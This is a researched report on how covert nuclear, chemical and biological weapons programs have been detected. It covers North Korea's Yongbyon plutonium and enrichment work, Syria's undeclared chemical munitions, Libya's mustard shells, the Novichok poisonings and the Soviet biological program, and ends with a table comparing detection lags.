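By the mid-1980s, American intelligence had noticed North Korea building a small reactor at Yongbyon, according to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994). The reactor could make enough plutonium for about one bomb a year. Under Soviet pressure, North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years, and foreign governments largely lost interest in the meantime. The reactor started up in 1986, and North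 Korea began building a reprocessing plant in about 1987, according to the IAEA.

In its first declaration, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods in a single run of the plant in 1990. Inspectors sampled this plutonium and the liquid waste from the process. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle the purified metal.

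Inspectors could date the reprocessing from the wipe samples. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into another element, americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount present in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. The samples pointed to separate runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Plutonium also shows how long its fuel spent in the reactor, because the share of plutonium-240 rises with time. The declared plutonium and the declared waste would have had the same isotope mix if they had come from the same rods, but their mixes differed. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that they were like "two gloves which don't match" and that there should be two more gloves somewhere, meaning undeclared plutonium and waste (IAEA, 1993).

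North Korea had plutonium it hadn't declared, but the chemistry could not show whether this was grams or kilograms. It was a few tens of grams at most if it came from an old Soviet-supplied research reactor, but could be several kilograms if North Korea had secretly removed fuel from the newer reactor. Albright, who also drew on intelligence, put the total at 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. He warned that such estimates might be high, because nobody wanted to be caught underestimating. North Korea said that waste from a 1975 experiment had got into the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought its explanations could account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes.

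### The inspection North Korea refused

The missing waste was the best way to find out how much plutonium there was. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Council that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

American satellite pictures showed two places at Yongbyon where the waste might be. One had the layout of a Soviet-style waste store, and North Korea had covered it with earth and planted trees there. The other was a two-storey building near the reprocessing plant, with earth piled around the lower floor so that only the upper one showed. IAEA officials had visited this building in September 1992, before they saw the pictures, and had noticed only a one-storey military building.

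North Korea had earlier invited the IAEA to visit any site, but it now withdrew the offer. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records North Korea's objections that both sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally asked for a special inspection, the first the agency had requested at an undeclared site. The board looked at the satellite pictures in a closed meeting and backed him on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT.

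The board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council voted, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. It still refused to open the two sites, and no inspector has ever seen what is underground there.

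### The crisis of 1994

Inspectors returned to the declared sites in March 1994, but the IAEA reported that North Korea blocked some of the agreed checks at the reprocessing plant. In May, North Korea began unloading the reactor.

The fuel in the reactor was the other good record of the reactor's past operation. North Korea claimed that nearly all of it had been there since 1986. Inspectors could have tested the claim by measuring a few hundred rods from known positions in the core. North Korea offered to let them sample rods after it had moved them all to a storage pond, where nobody could tell which position a rod had come from. The agency had expected the unloading to take at least two months, but the operators worked around the clock with a faster machine unknown to Western intelligence. By 2 June it was too late to select the rods. Albright estimates that the unloaded fuel held about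 25 kg of plutonium, enough for four or five bombs.

The United States then sought UN sanctions, but China and Japan opposed them, so it drafted a plan to phase them in. The IAEA cut off its technical aid to North Korea, worth about $250,000 a year. North Korea resigned from the agency and repeated a warning that sanctions would mean war. In mid-June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, who agreed to freeze the program while the two governments negotiated.

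### What the Agreed Framework froze

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea would shut down its reactor and reprocessing plant, stop building two larger reactors, and eventually dismantle them all. It would not reprocess the fuel it had already unloaded, and IAEA inspectors would stay at Yongbyon to verify compliance. In return, an American-led consortium would supply heavy fuel oil and build two power reactors, less suited to making bomb material, by about 2003. The new reactors would cost about $4 billion, with South Korea paying more than half.

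The freeze covered far more than the small reactor. One of the unfinished reactors was due for completion in 1995 and could have made 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

But the deal left inspectors unable to check how much plutonium North Korea had already separated. North Korea did not have to open the two suspected waste sites until a significant portion of the new reactors was complete, which Fischer estimated would take five to seven years or more. He writes that the United States in effect decided it could live with not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had, as long as North Korea made no more. American critics complained that North Korea was being rewarded for stopping something it should never have started. Fischer notes that none of them had a credible alternative.

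The inspectors also monitored only North Korea's plutonium program. They could not search the rest of the country for centrifuges, and during these years North Korea got centrifuge designs and samples from Khan's network.

### From the enrichment dispute to the first test

In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew they had a secret uranium enrichment program. The Americans said the officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied that they had. In November the United States and its partners stopped fuel oil shipments to North Korea. North Korea then removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors, who left on 31 December (Wolfsthal 2003, *Getting Back to Go*). Within weeks the press reported that American satellites had detected trucks moving fuel rods at Yongbyon.

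On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. In February the IAEA's board again reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. North Korea restarted the reactor and said it had reprocessed the fuel that had been in storage since 1994. In 2005, during talks among six governments, it promised to disarm, but on 9 October 2006 it carried out its first nuclear test.

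The evidence for enrichment in 2002 was weaker than the accusation suggested. In November of that year, the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that might make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year by mid-decade. In 2007, after the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, American intelligence officials said they had only moderate confidence that the program still existed.

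In November 2010, North Korea invited Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to Yongbyon and showed him a modern hall with what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in a building at the fuel plant, which inspectors had been able to watch until North Korea expelled them for the last time in April 2009. Outside experts hadn't located it, although commercial satellites photographed Yongbyon regularly. North Korea had finished the work in about a year and a half, which suggested that it had first built and tested centrifuges somewhere else. The 2002 accusation that it had an enrichment program was right in substance, but outsiders didn't see a centrifuge plant until eight years later, and then only because North Korea chose to show them one.

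### What outsiders can see now

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources, including North Korean propaganda photographs. It now finds new buildings fairly quickly. According to CSIS, a research institute in Washington, workers began a new building at Yongbyon in December 2024. Less than six months later, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that the building resembled the enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. After Kim Jong Un toured a new enrichment plant in June 2026, the agency compared the published photographs with images of the building under construction and concluded that they showed the same place (The Straits Times, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*).

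The agency counts centrifuge cascades but can't confirm how many machines each one has, how good they are or how much they run, according to Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026).

| Enrichment site | How outsiders learned of it | Estimated cascades |
|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon, original plant | North Korea showed it to Hecker in 2010 | About 12, with a further extension externally complete in October 2026 |
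| Kangson | Independent researchers identified it publicly in 2018 | About 24; an annex seems to have started up in January 2026 |
| Yongbyon, second plant | The IAEA flagged the building in June 2025 | Room for up to 28 |
| Kusong | Suspected | Unknown |

South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that four North Korean uranium enrichment plants were running every day, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists Kusong among North Korea's probable enrichment sites.

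*New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, cites an estimate by VERTIC, a London verification organisation, that the two Yongbyon plants and Kangson could together make about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. That is roughly 13 IAEA significant quantities, and more than ten times the capacity that Hecker's hosts claimed for the hall they showed him. The old reactor adds a little plutonium. *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025), from the Institute for Science and International Security, estimates that North Korea separated 4 to 6 kg in its latest reprocessing run.

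Estimates of the arsenal depend heavily on how much uranium the plants have already made. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) bases its estimates mainly on the forces outsiders can observe and the bomb material a state has probably produced. Their institute, SIPRI in Stockholm, estimates that North Korea has about 60 assembled warheads and material for at least 30 more, DW reports. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) cites outside experts who estimate about 50 assembled warheads and material for up to 90. President Trump said 57 in August, according to The Asia Business Daily's *First U.S. President to Publicly Address Issue* (2026), and Grossi spoke in April of "a few dozen warheads" (Euronews, 2026). A South Korean defence researcher thinks North Korea may already have 130 to 150, nearly all of them uranium bombs,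 according to Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*. The 2026 estimates from SIPRI and the experts cited to Congress are close, but this doesn't make them reliable, since they use similar methods and nobody has been inside the plants to check.

Inspectors are unlikely to get back in soon. Laura Rockwood, who helped negotiate the 1992 agreement for the IAEA, told NK News that North Korea probably still resents the agency for catching it then, though it might accept inspectors as part of a wider deal. Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, argues that any such deal would need North Korea to declare all its enrichment and reprocessing plants. Undeclared plants helped prevent a deal at Hanoi in February 2019, when Kim offered to give up the plants at Yongbyon in return for relief from most sanctions. Trump refused, partly because American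 intelligence knew of enrichment elsewhere.

### The end of the UN panel

From 2009 a UN panel of experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. Its regular reports described ships passing oil to each other at sea and hackers stealing money for the weapons program. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, and the panel closed at the end of April. Russia was by then buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American commander in South Korea said in 2025 that Russia was sharing more nuclear and missile-related technology in return for the weapons.

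In October 2024 the United States and ten other countries, including South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do the panel's work. It published its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. The team can draw on its members' intelligence, and Russia can't veto its reports. But it has no UN mandate, and China and Russia, whose companies and ports matter most to enforcing the sanctions, are not members. The sanctions remain in force.

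### Testing the explanations against the dates

One common explanation is that there was no acceptable military option. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. Bombing could have destroyed the reactor, but not a few kilograms of plutonium hidden elsewhere. These obstacles existed from 1994 to 2002, when North Korea made no plutonium at Yongbyon, and also in 2003, when it started again. So the lack of a military option explains why governments had to bargain, but not why the bargain failed when it did.

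Others, including Hecker, blame Washington for abandoning the deal too soon, and the dates give this view a good deal of support. The freeze held for eight years. Less than four years after it ended, North Korea tested a bomb, most likely made with plutonium that inspectors had been guarding. In 2002 the enrichment program was only suspected, and nobody could find a plant. The stored fuel was known to hold enough plutonium for several bombs, and ending the deal over the suspected program gave North Korea that plutonium. The new reactors were also years behind schedule, so North Korea was not the only party that had fallen short.

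Still, North Korea sought centrifuges while the freeze was in force, so keeping the deal would not have ended its ambitions. Inspectors were due to get access to the waste sites, the best check on its honesty, only near the end of the deal, and nobody knows whether North Korea would have let them in. Keeping the deal would probably have delayed the first nuclear test by years and kept the arsenal smaller, but it might not have prevented a bomb.

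Weak and divided enforcement fits more of the dates than any other explanation. All three reprocessing runs that the samples revealed, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, took place while North Korea was overdue with its safeguards agreement and no government was pressing it hard. The Security Council responded to the 1993 breach only with an invitation, and it took no action when North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. It imposed its first sanctions in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test. The toughest sanctions, which China and Russia supported, came in 2016 and 2017, when North Korea already had a tested arsenal to protect.

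It is less clear that tougher action would have worked. In 1994 governments held back partly because they took North Korea's threat of war seriously, so the lack of a military option also weakened the diplomacy. The wish to rescue a deal gave North Korea leverage as well. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* points out that when North Korea refused access, the IAEA and the main governments had an incentive to keep negotiating rather than break off. The best chance to press North Korea at low risk was probably between 1987, when the safeguards agreement fell due, and 1989, when the reprocessing seems to have begun. American intelligence knew about the reactor by then, and North Korea had little or no plutonium.

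## How have violations of the chemical weapons treaty come to light?

In North Korea, inspectors needed about two months of sampling to show that a nuclear declaration was false. It took far longer to show that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was false. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by 2014 inspectors from the OPCW, which enforces the treaty, doubted that Syria had declared everything. They did not find hidden chemical bombs until May 2026, seventeen months after rebels overthrew the government that had hidden them.

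Routine inspections did not expose any of the best-known violations of the chemical and biological treaties.

| What a state hid | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons program | About 16 years, from 1973 to 1989 | A scientist defected to Britain |
| Novichok nerve agents, which Russia never declared | Just over 20 years after Russia joined the treaty, though a chemist had described them in 1992 | A poisoning in England in 2018 |
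| Mustard gas shells in Libya | 7 years, from 2004 to 2011 | A new government declared them |
| Chemical bombs and rockets in Syria | 12 years, from 2013 to 2026 | Sarin attacks in 2017 showed that Syria still had the agent, and a new government let inspectors search for the munitions |

### What inspectors check

From the start, one of the two main jobs of OPCW inspectors was to watch members destroy the weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, most of it Russian and American. The Convention set a final deadline of 2012, which both countries missed. Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, recalls long and "sometimes fierce debates" before members let the two countries continue past the deadline. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

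Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants that handle substances a weapons program could use. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 inspections of all kinds between April 1997 and June 2014. They covered over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that members had declared. These visits are cooperative, and inspectors check that the declaration is accurate. The OPCW's revised budget for 2027 pays for 241 industrial inspections. At that pace, an average site would be visited about once every twenty years, though inspectors go more often to the riskier ones.

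As with the older nuclear safeguards, a state can defeat these checks by leaving a site off the list. The challenge inspection was supposed to prevent that.

### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

No member has demanded a challenge inspection of another since the Convention came into force in 1997. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as uncharted territory. In 2026, members and the OPCW dealt with Syria, Ukraine and Sudan through milder procedures, such as technical visits and exchanges of questions between governments. There are serious allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, but the OPCW's director-general said in March that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request to investigate and that his staff could not act on their own initiative (*Opening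 Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

Diplomats and scholars offer several reasons why states don't use challenge inspections. The accuser has to make its case openly, but its best evidence may be secret. The accused state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they land, and it is allowed to cover equipment and papers that it says have nothing to do with chemical weapons. If the inspectors then found nothing, a guilty state could claim that they had cleared it. The accused could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own military bases or chemical companies. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection.

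The reluctance also reinforces itself, because it looks extreme to use a tool that nobody has used in almost thirty years. The OPCW lacks the routine access that the Additional Protocol gives the IAEA, so it can visit undeclared sites only if a member makes an accusation or the state concerned agrees.

A challenge inspection might not have helped much in Syria. The treaty member requesting one has to name the site, and until Syria's government fell, outsiders knew of many suspicious sites but not which ones held weapons.

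### Syria joins the treaty

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The American government counted more than 1,400 dead, while other early counts were several hundred. Western intelligence agencies had tracked Syria's stockpile for decades, and a Syrian official had admitted to having such weapons the year before. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it had no duty to declare them.

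The United States threatened air strikes. To avert them, Syria agreed to a Russian and American plan to join the Convention and give up its weapons. The UN Security Council backed the plan unanimously in Resolution 2118 and said it would impose measures if Syria did not comply.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, mainly mustard gas and ingredients for the nerve agents sarin and VX. It listed 26 locations, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The last of the declared chemicals left the country by ship in June 2014. An American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea, and plants in Europe and the United States had destroyed the rest by January 2016. Removing this much during a civil war was a major achievement, and it left Syria with far fewer chemical weapons.

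### The gaps in Syria's declaration

In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to check Syria's declaration. The team interviewed Syrian officials, compared documents and took samples. Samples from some sites contained traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared making or handling there. Syria would then offer a new explanation or amend its declaration, and it made more than a dozen amendments.

The team raised 26 issues and had settled only seven by March 2026, the OPCW reports. The unresolved issues involve possibly large quantities of undeclared agent and munitions. From 2014 onwards, the OPCW told the Security Council that it could not confirm the declaration was complete, according to Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction*. The inspectors therefore noticed the problem within about a year, but they depended on the Syrian government for access and answers.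 The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(c)* (2025) describes 11 years of obstruction.

Meanwhile the attacks continued, and from 2014 helicopters dropped chlorine cylinders on rebel areas. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that towns use to treat their water, so destroying Syria's declared agents did not remove it. The European teaching text *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* cites these attacks as proof that a government can wage chemical warfare without the traditional agents.

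Sarin attacks also resumed, at Ltamenah in March 2017 and at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, where more than 80 people died. The OPCW had kept samples of Syria's sarin ingredients from the stock it had destroyed, and laboratories found the same distinctive impurities in sarin from Khan Shaykhun. Investigators concluded that the sarin had most likely come from Syria's original stockpile, implying that Syria had kept some back. This is strong evidence against the government, since a rebel group would have had to steal the ingredient from the army or copy an unusual recipe exactly.

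### Naming the attackers

Identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria took longer than confirming their use. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which began work in 2014, could determine only whether an attack had taken place. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify the attackers. The team blamed Syria for the attack on Khan Shaykhun and several chlorine attacks, and the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard gas. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in late 2017.

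In June 2018, after a chlorine attack on Douma killed about 43 people, a special conference of the Convention's members, where no country has a veto, voted to give the OPCW itself the power to identify attackers in Syria. In its first report, published in 2020, the new Investigation and Identification Team held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

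By January 2026 the team had published five reports on seven attacks, attributing six to Syrian government forces and one to Islamic State. The latest report found "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian military helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a cave system in Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court would use. Under its former president, Bashar al-Assad, Syria denied all use of chemical weapons, and it did not let the team into the country until he had fallen. The investigators had to rely on evidence such as witnesses, flight records, and samples that others had collected.

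### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Assad's government collapsed on 8 December 2024. The new authorities invited the OPCW in, and its director-general visited Damascus two months later. By November 2025 its experts had been to 19 sites and interviewed people who had worked on the weapons. They concluded that Assad's government had deliberately left important parts of the program out of its declarations and had "continuously but unsuccessfully tried to mislead" the organisation (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference*, 2025). The deception seems to have been partly successful, since it protected the weapons even though it did not convince the inspectors.

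Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now thinks that more than 100 others may have played some part in the country's chemical weapons program. The OPCW had visited 20 locations by March 2026, several more than once. Samples from one contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples from another showed signs of nerve agents.

An early visit showed how easily evidence can disappear, even with a friendly government. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors asked the authorities to keep the cylinders there, but could not safely visit until late January 2026, and when they arrived the cylinders were gone. Officials said the next day that somebody had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard the inspectors saw parts that may have come from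 the cylinders, and the authorities opened an investigation.

In May 2026, inspectors made the main find, dozens of undeclared munitions at several sites between Hama, Homs and Latakia. These included aerial bombs of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to a United Nations (2026) briefing. UN News' *Syria* reports that inspectors also found rockets of the type used in Ghouta. These finds support the earlier attributions, which Russia had always disputed. Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself".

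Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration, and OPCW teams verified their destruction in August. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). In early November another team found what it believes is equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

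Nobody knows yet how much is left in Syria. The new government has handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*, and experts are still working through them. Money may run out before they finish. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, mostly because the United States had not paid its full dues. Dallafior told staff that operations would pause in December while the organisation revised its plans for 2027, including its missions to Syria (The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026)).

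### Libya's hidden shells

Libya had gone through something similar on a smaller scale. It joined the Convention in early 2004, weeks after renouncing its weapons programs, and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas. It had destroyed roughly half of it when its equipment broke down in early 2011, just as the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began.

After Gaddafi fell, Libya's new government told the OPCW about weapons he had not declared, including several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard gas. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012, and Libya had destroyed the shells by early 2014 with American and German help.

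Nobody has established why Gaddafi kept the shells. There were too few to matter much in a war, and he had already given up the far more valuable nuclear program. Governments had held Libya up as a model of voluntary disarmament, and inspectors had visited its declared chemical sites for seven years without learning of the shells. But not every gap in a declaration is deliberate. Albania found about 16 tonnes of mustard gas in forgotten bunkers years after joining the Convention, and reported it.

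### The Novichok poisonings

In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had finished destroying the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared. In March 2018 someone put a nerve agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, in the English city of Salisbury. He and his daughter were poisoned but survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection to him, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the agent and gave it to her.

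British scientists identified the poison used in Salisbury as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists developed in secret from the 1970s. OPCW laboratories confirmed this and noted that the sample was very pure. The OPCW didn't say who had made it, since that was outside its task. Britain blamed Russia on the basis of intelligence and later charged two men it identified as Russian military intelligence officers, whom cameras had filmed in the city.

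Russia denied any part in the attack, said it had no Novichok program, and suggested that Britain or another Western country had made the poison. It was still circulating notes about Salisbury to other members in February 2026.

Novichoks were publicly known before Salisbury. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet program, described them in the Russian press in 1992, and the authorities jailed him for it. He later published their formulas in a book. Cables published by WikiLeaks show that Washington told its diplomats in 2009 to avoid the subject, apparently for fear of spreading the knowledge. Governments chose not to ask Russia publicly about the gap in its declaration. In 2019, after Salisbury, members of the Convention added Novichoks to the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals.

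In August 2020 Alexei Navalny, Russia's best-known opposition politician, collapsed on a flight from Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a Novichok-type agent in his samples, and the OPCW confirmed the finding. The variant was not among those that members had just added to the Convention's list of controlled chemicals. Russia said its doctors had found no poison. In 2021, 45 countries formally questioned Russia under the Convention, and Russia replied with questions of its own. None of the 45 requested a challenge inspection.

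Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison that occurs naturally in a South American frog and can also be made by chemists. Russia rejects the accusation. The Convention bans the use of any poison to kill, whatever its source, so it covers this case. But declarations and factory inspections would be unlikely to reveal a few milligrams of epibatidine.

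### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia have accused each other of using chemicals in the war. OPCW experts made three technical visits to Ukraine and published their reports between November 2024 and June 2025. For each report, two laboratories working separately found the tear gas CS in grenades and soil that Ukrainian investigators had collected at the front. Police may use CS, but the Convention forbids it as a method of warfare.

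The experts identified the chemical but had no mandate to say who had used it. Ukraine, one of the warring sides, supplied the samples, though the OPCW checked that it had kept a proper record of their handling. Dutch and German intelligence services have accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, but the OPCW's visits did not confirm this.

Inspectors cannot catch such use in advance. A country must declare the tear gas it holds for its police but need not accept regular inspections of it, as the OPCW pointed out. In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation, which blamed Russian forces. The British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* says that the OPCW's staff have confirmed that the report's methods meet their standards.

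### The Soviet biological program

The Soviet Union took advantage of the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspectors. In about 1973, a year after signing the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The program, including military laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people.

An accident almost exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people living downwind. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and several respected Western scientists found this plausible. The treaty gave other countries no right to inspect the plant, so they could not settle the question, and the program continued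 to grow.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons program in detail. American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 the two countries' experts toured four institutes. The Soviets had cleared away much of the evidence and denied everything, but the visitors saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, such as a chamber for testing explosions. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and revealed more. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed. Russia promised to let foreigners visit its military biological sites as well, but it never did.

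In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) blame the Soviet deception on the biological weapons treaty's lack of verification and its reliance on states' own reports. They are right that inspectors would have made the lie harder to keep up. At Sverdlovsk, inspectors with a right to take samples could probably have shown where the anthrax came from. But the chemical weapons treaty does have inspectors, and Syria still hid bombs from them for twelve years. Inspectors can only check places they can visit. Foreigners had no access to the Soviet sites until a defector told them where to look, and even then their hosts had time to prepare.

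### Why small stocks survive

The Convention's inspectors have done very well with large arsenals. To fight a chemical war, an army needs hundreds of tonnes of agent, plus factories, depots and trained troops, which a government can hardly deny having. Once the government admits to the stock, counting and destroying it is slow and expensive, but inspectors know how to do it. Nearly all the chemical weapons that existed in 1997 are gone.

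The remnants of a chemical weapons program are much easier to hide than an enrichment plant. The 42 Syrian bombs would fit in a small warehouse, and the poison in the Salisbury perfume bottle weighed a few grams at most. When governments used hidden agents, laboratories could usually identify the chemical, and in Syria's case they could match it to its source, but only after people had died.

The known cases may also overrepresent violations that came to light because someone used the weapons. They would not include a hidden stock that nobody has used in a country whose government has not fallen. The United States accuses Iran and Myanmar, among others, of breaking the Convention, but no inspector has tested either claim at an undeclared site.

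### What penalties followed

Syria's penalties came late. The UN Security Council had threatened measures against it in Resolution 2118, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, five weeks before the Khan Shaykhun attack. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after that attack, and the United States, Britain and France struck more sites after the Douma attack. The European Union, Britain and the United States also sanctioned officials and scientists. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used in the Ltamenah attacks. Syria ignored the demand, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its right to vote and hold office in the organisation, the first time they had done this to any member.

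The suspension had no visible effect on Assad, who declared nothing further of importance. The Executive Council lifted the suspension by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal that 67 countries sponsored (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, 2026).

Individuals may now face more serious consequences. Syria has arrested 18 people suspected of working on the program, including former major generals, according to JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad over the Ghouta attack in 2023. France's highest court annulled it in 2025 because he was head of state when it was issued. Judges then issued a new one for Assad, who lives in Russia.

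Russia has faced modest consequences. After the Salisbury attack, more than 20 countries expelled over 100 Russian diplomats, and the United States imposed trade sanctions. The European Union later sanctioned officials and a research institute over Navalny's poisoning. In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council, but it kept its vote in the full conference. Britain and Ukraine want the OPCW to identify who is using chemicals in the war, as it does for Syria. Its staff cannot start without a mandate from members, which requires consensus or two thirds of those voting, and members had not given one by November 2026.

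## How often and how soon are covert programs found?

The table compares twelve cases in which a state hid weapons work that a treaty banned or required it to declare. The detection lag is the time from the start of the secret work to its first discovery by any outsider. If the state already had the weapons, the lag starts at the false declaration.

| Program | Start | First discovery | Public | Lag in years | How far along | What gave it away |
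|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1989, by Britain | 1992 | 16 | Weapons developed | A defector |
| Novichok agents | 1970s | 1992 | 1992 | About 20 | Agents made | A chemist who went public |
| Iraqi enrichment | 1981 | 1991, by inspectors and American intelligence | 1991 | 9 | Some years from a plant that could supply a bomb | Defeat in war, then a defector, reconnaissance photographs and inspections |
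| Libyan centrifuges | Early 1980s, again from 1995 | 2000, by Britain | 2003 | 5 to 18 | Four or five years from a working plant | Surveillance of Khan's network |
| Iranian centrifuges | 1985 | 2002 | 2002 | 17 | Pilot plant nearly finished | An exile group |
| North Korean plutonium | 1989 | 1992, by IAEA inspectors | 1993 | 3 | Perhaps enough for one or two bombs | Chemical samples |
| Iranian warhead work | Late 1990s | 2004, by the United States | By 2007 | 5 or more | Main program already shut down | Documents from inside |
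| North Korean centrifuges | Late 1990s | 2002, by the United States | 2002 | About 4 | Unknown; a plant by 2010 | Purchases abroad |
| Iranian plant at Fordow | Early 2000s, or 2007 by Iran's account | By 2009, by Western intelligence | 2009 | 2 to 7 | No working centrifuges | Not published |
| Syrian reactor | About 2001 | 2007, by Israel | 2007 to 2008 | About 6 | Nearly complete | Photographs from inside |
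| Libyan mustard shells | 2004 | 2011 | 2012 | 7 | Usable weapons | A new government |
| Syrian chemical weapons | 2013 | 2017 for sarin, 2026 for bombs | Same years | 4 to 12 | Usable weapons | Sarin attacks, then a new government |

The median lag was five and a half years using the lower figure in each range and eight years using the higher.

Outsiders tended to find nuclear programs at an earlier stage than chemical and biological ones. As far as anyone knows, they discovered seven of the eight nuclear programs before the state had made enough material for a bomb, and the exception was North Korea's plutonium program. In all four chemical and biological cases, the state already had agents or finished weapons by the time of discovery. A five-year lag in detection can therefore still leave time to respond to a nuclear program, while a state that keeps back some of its chemical shells has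 usable weapons from the start.

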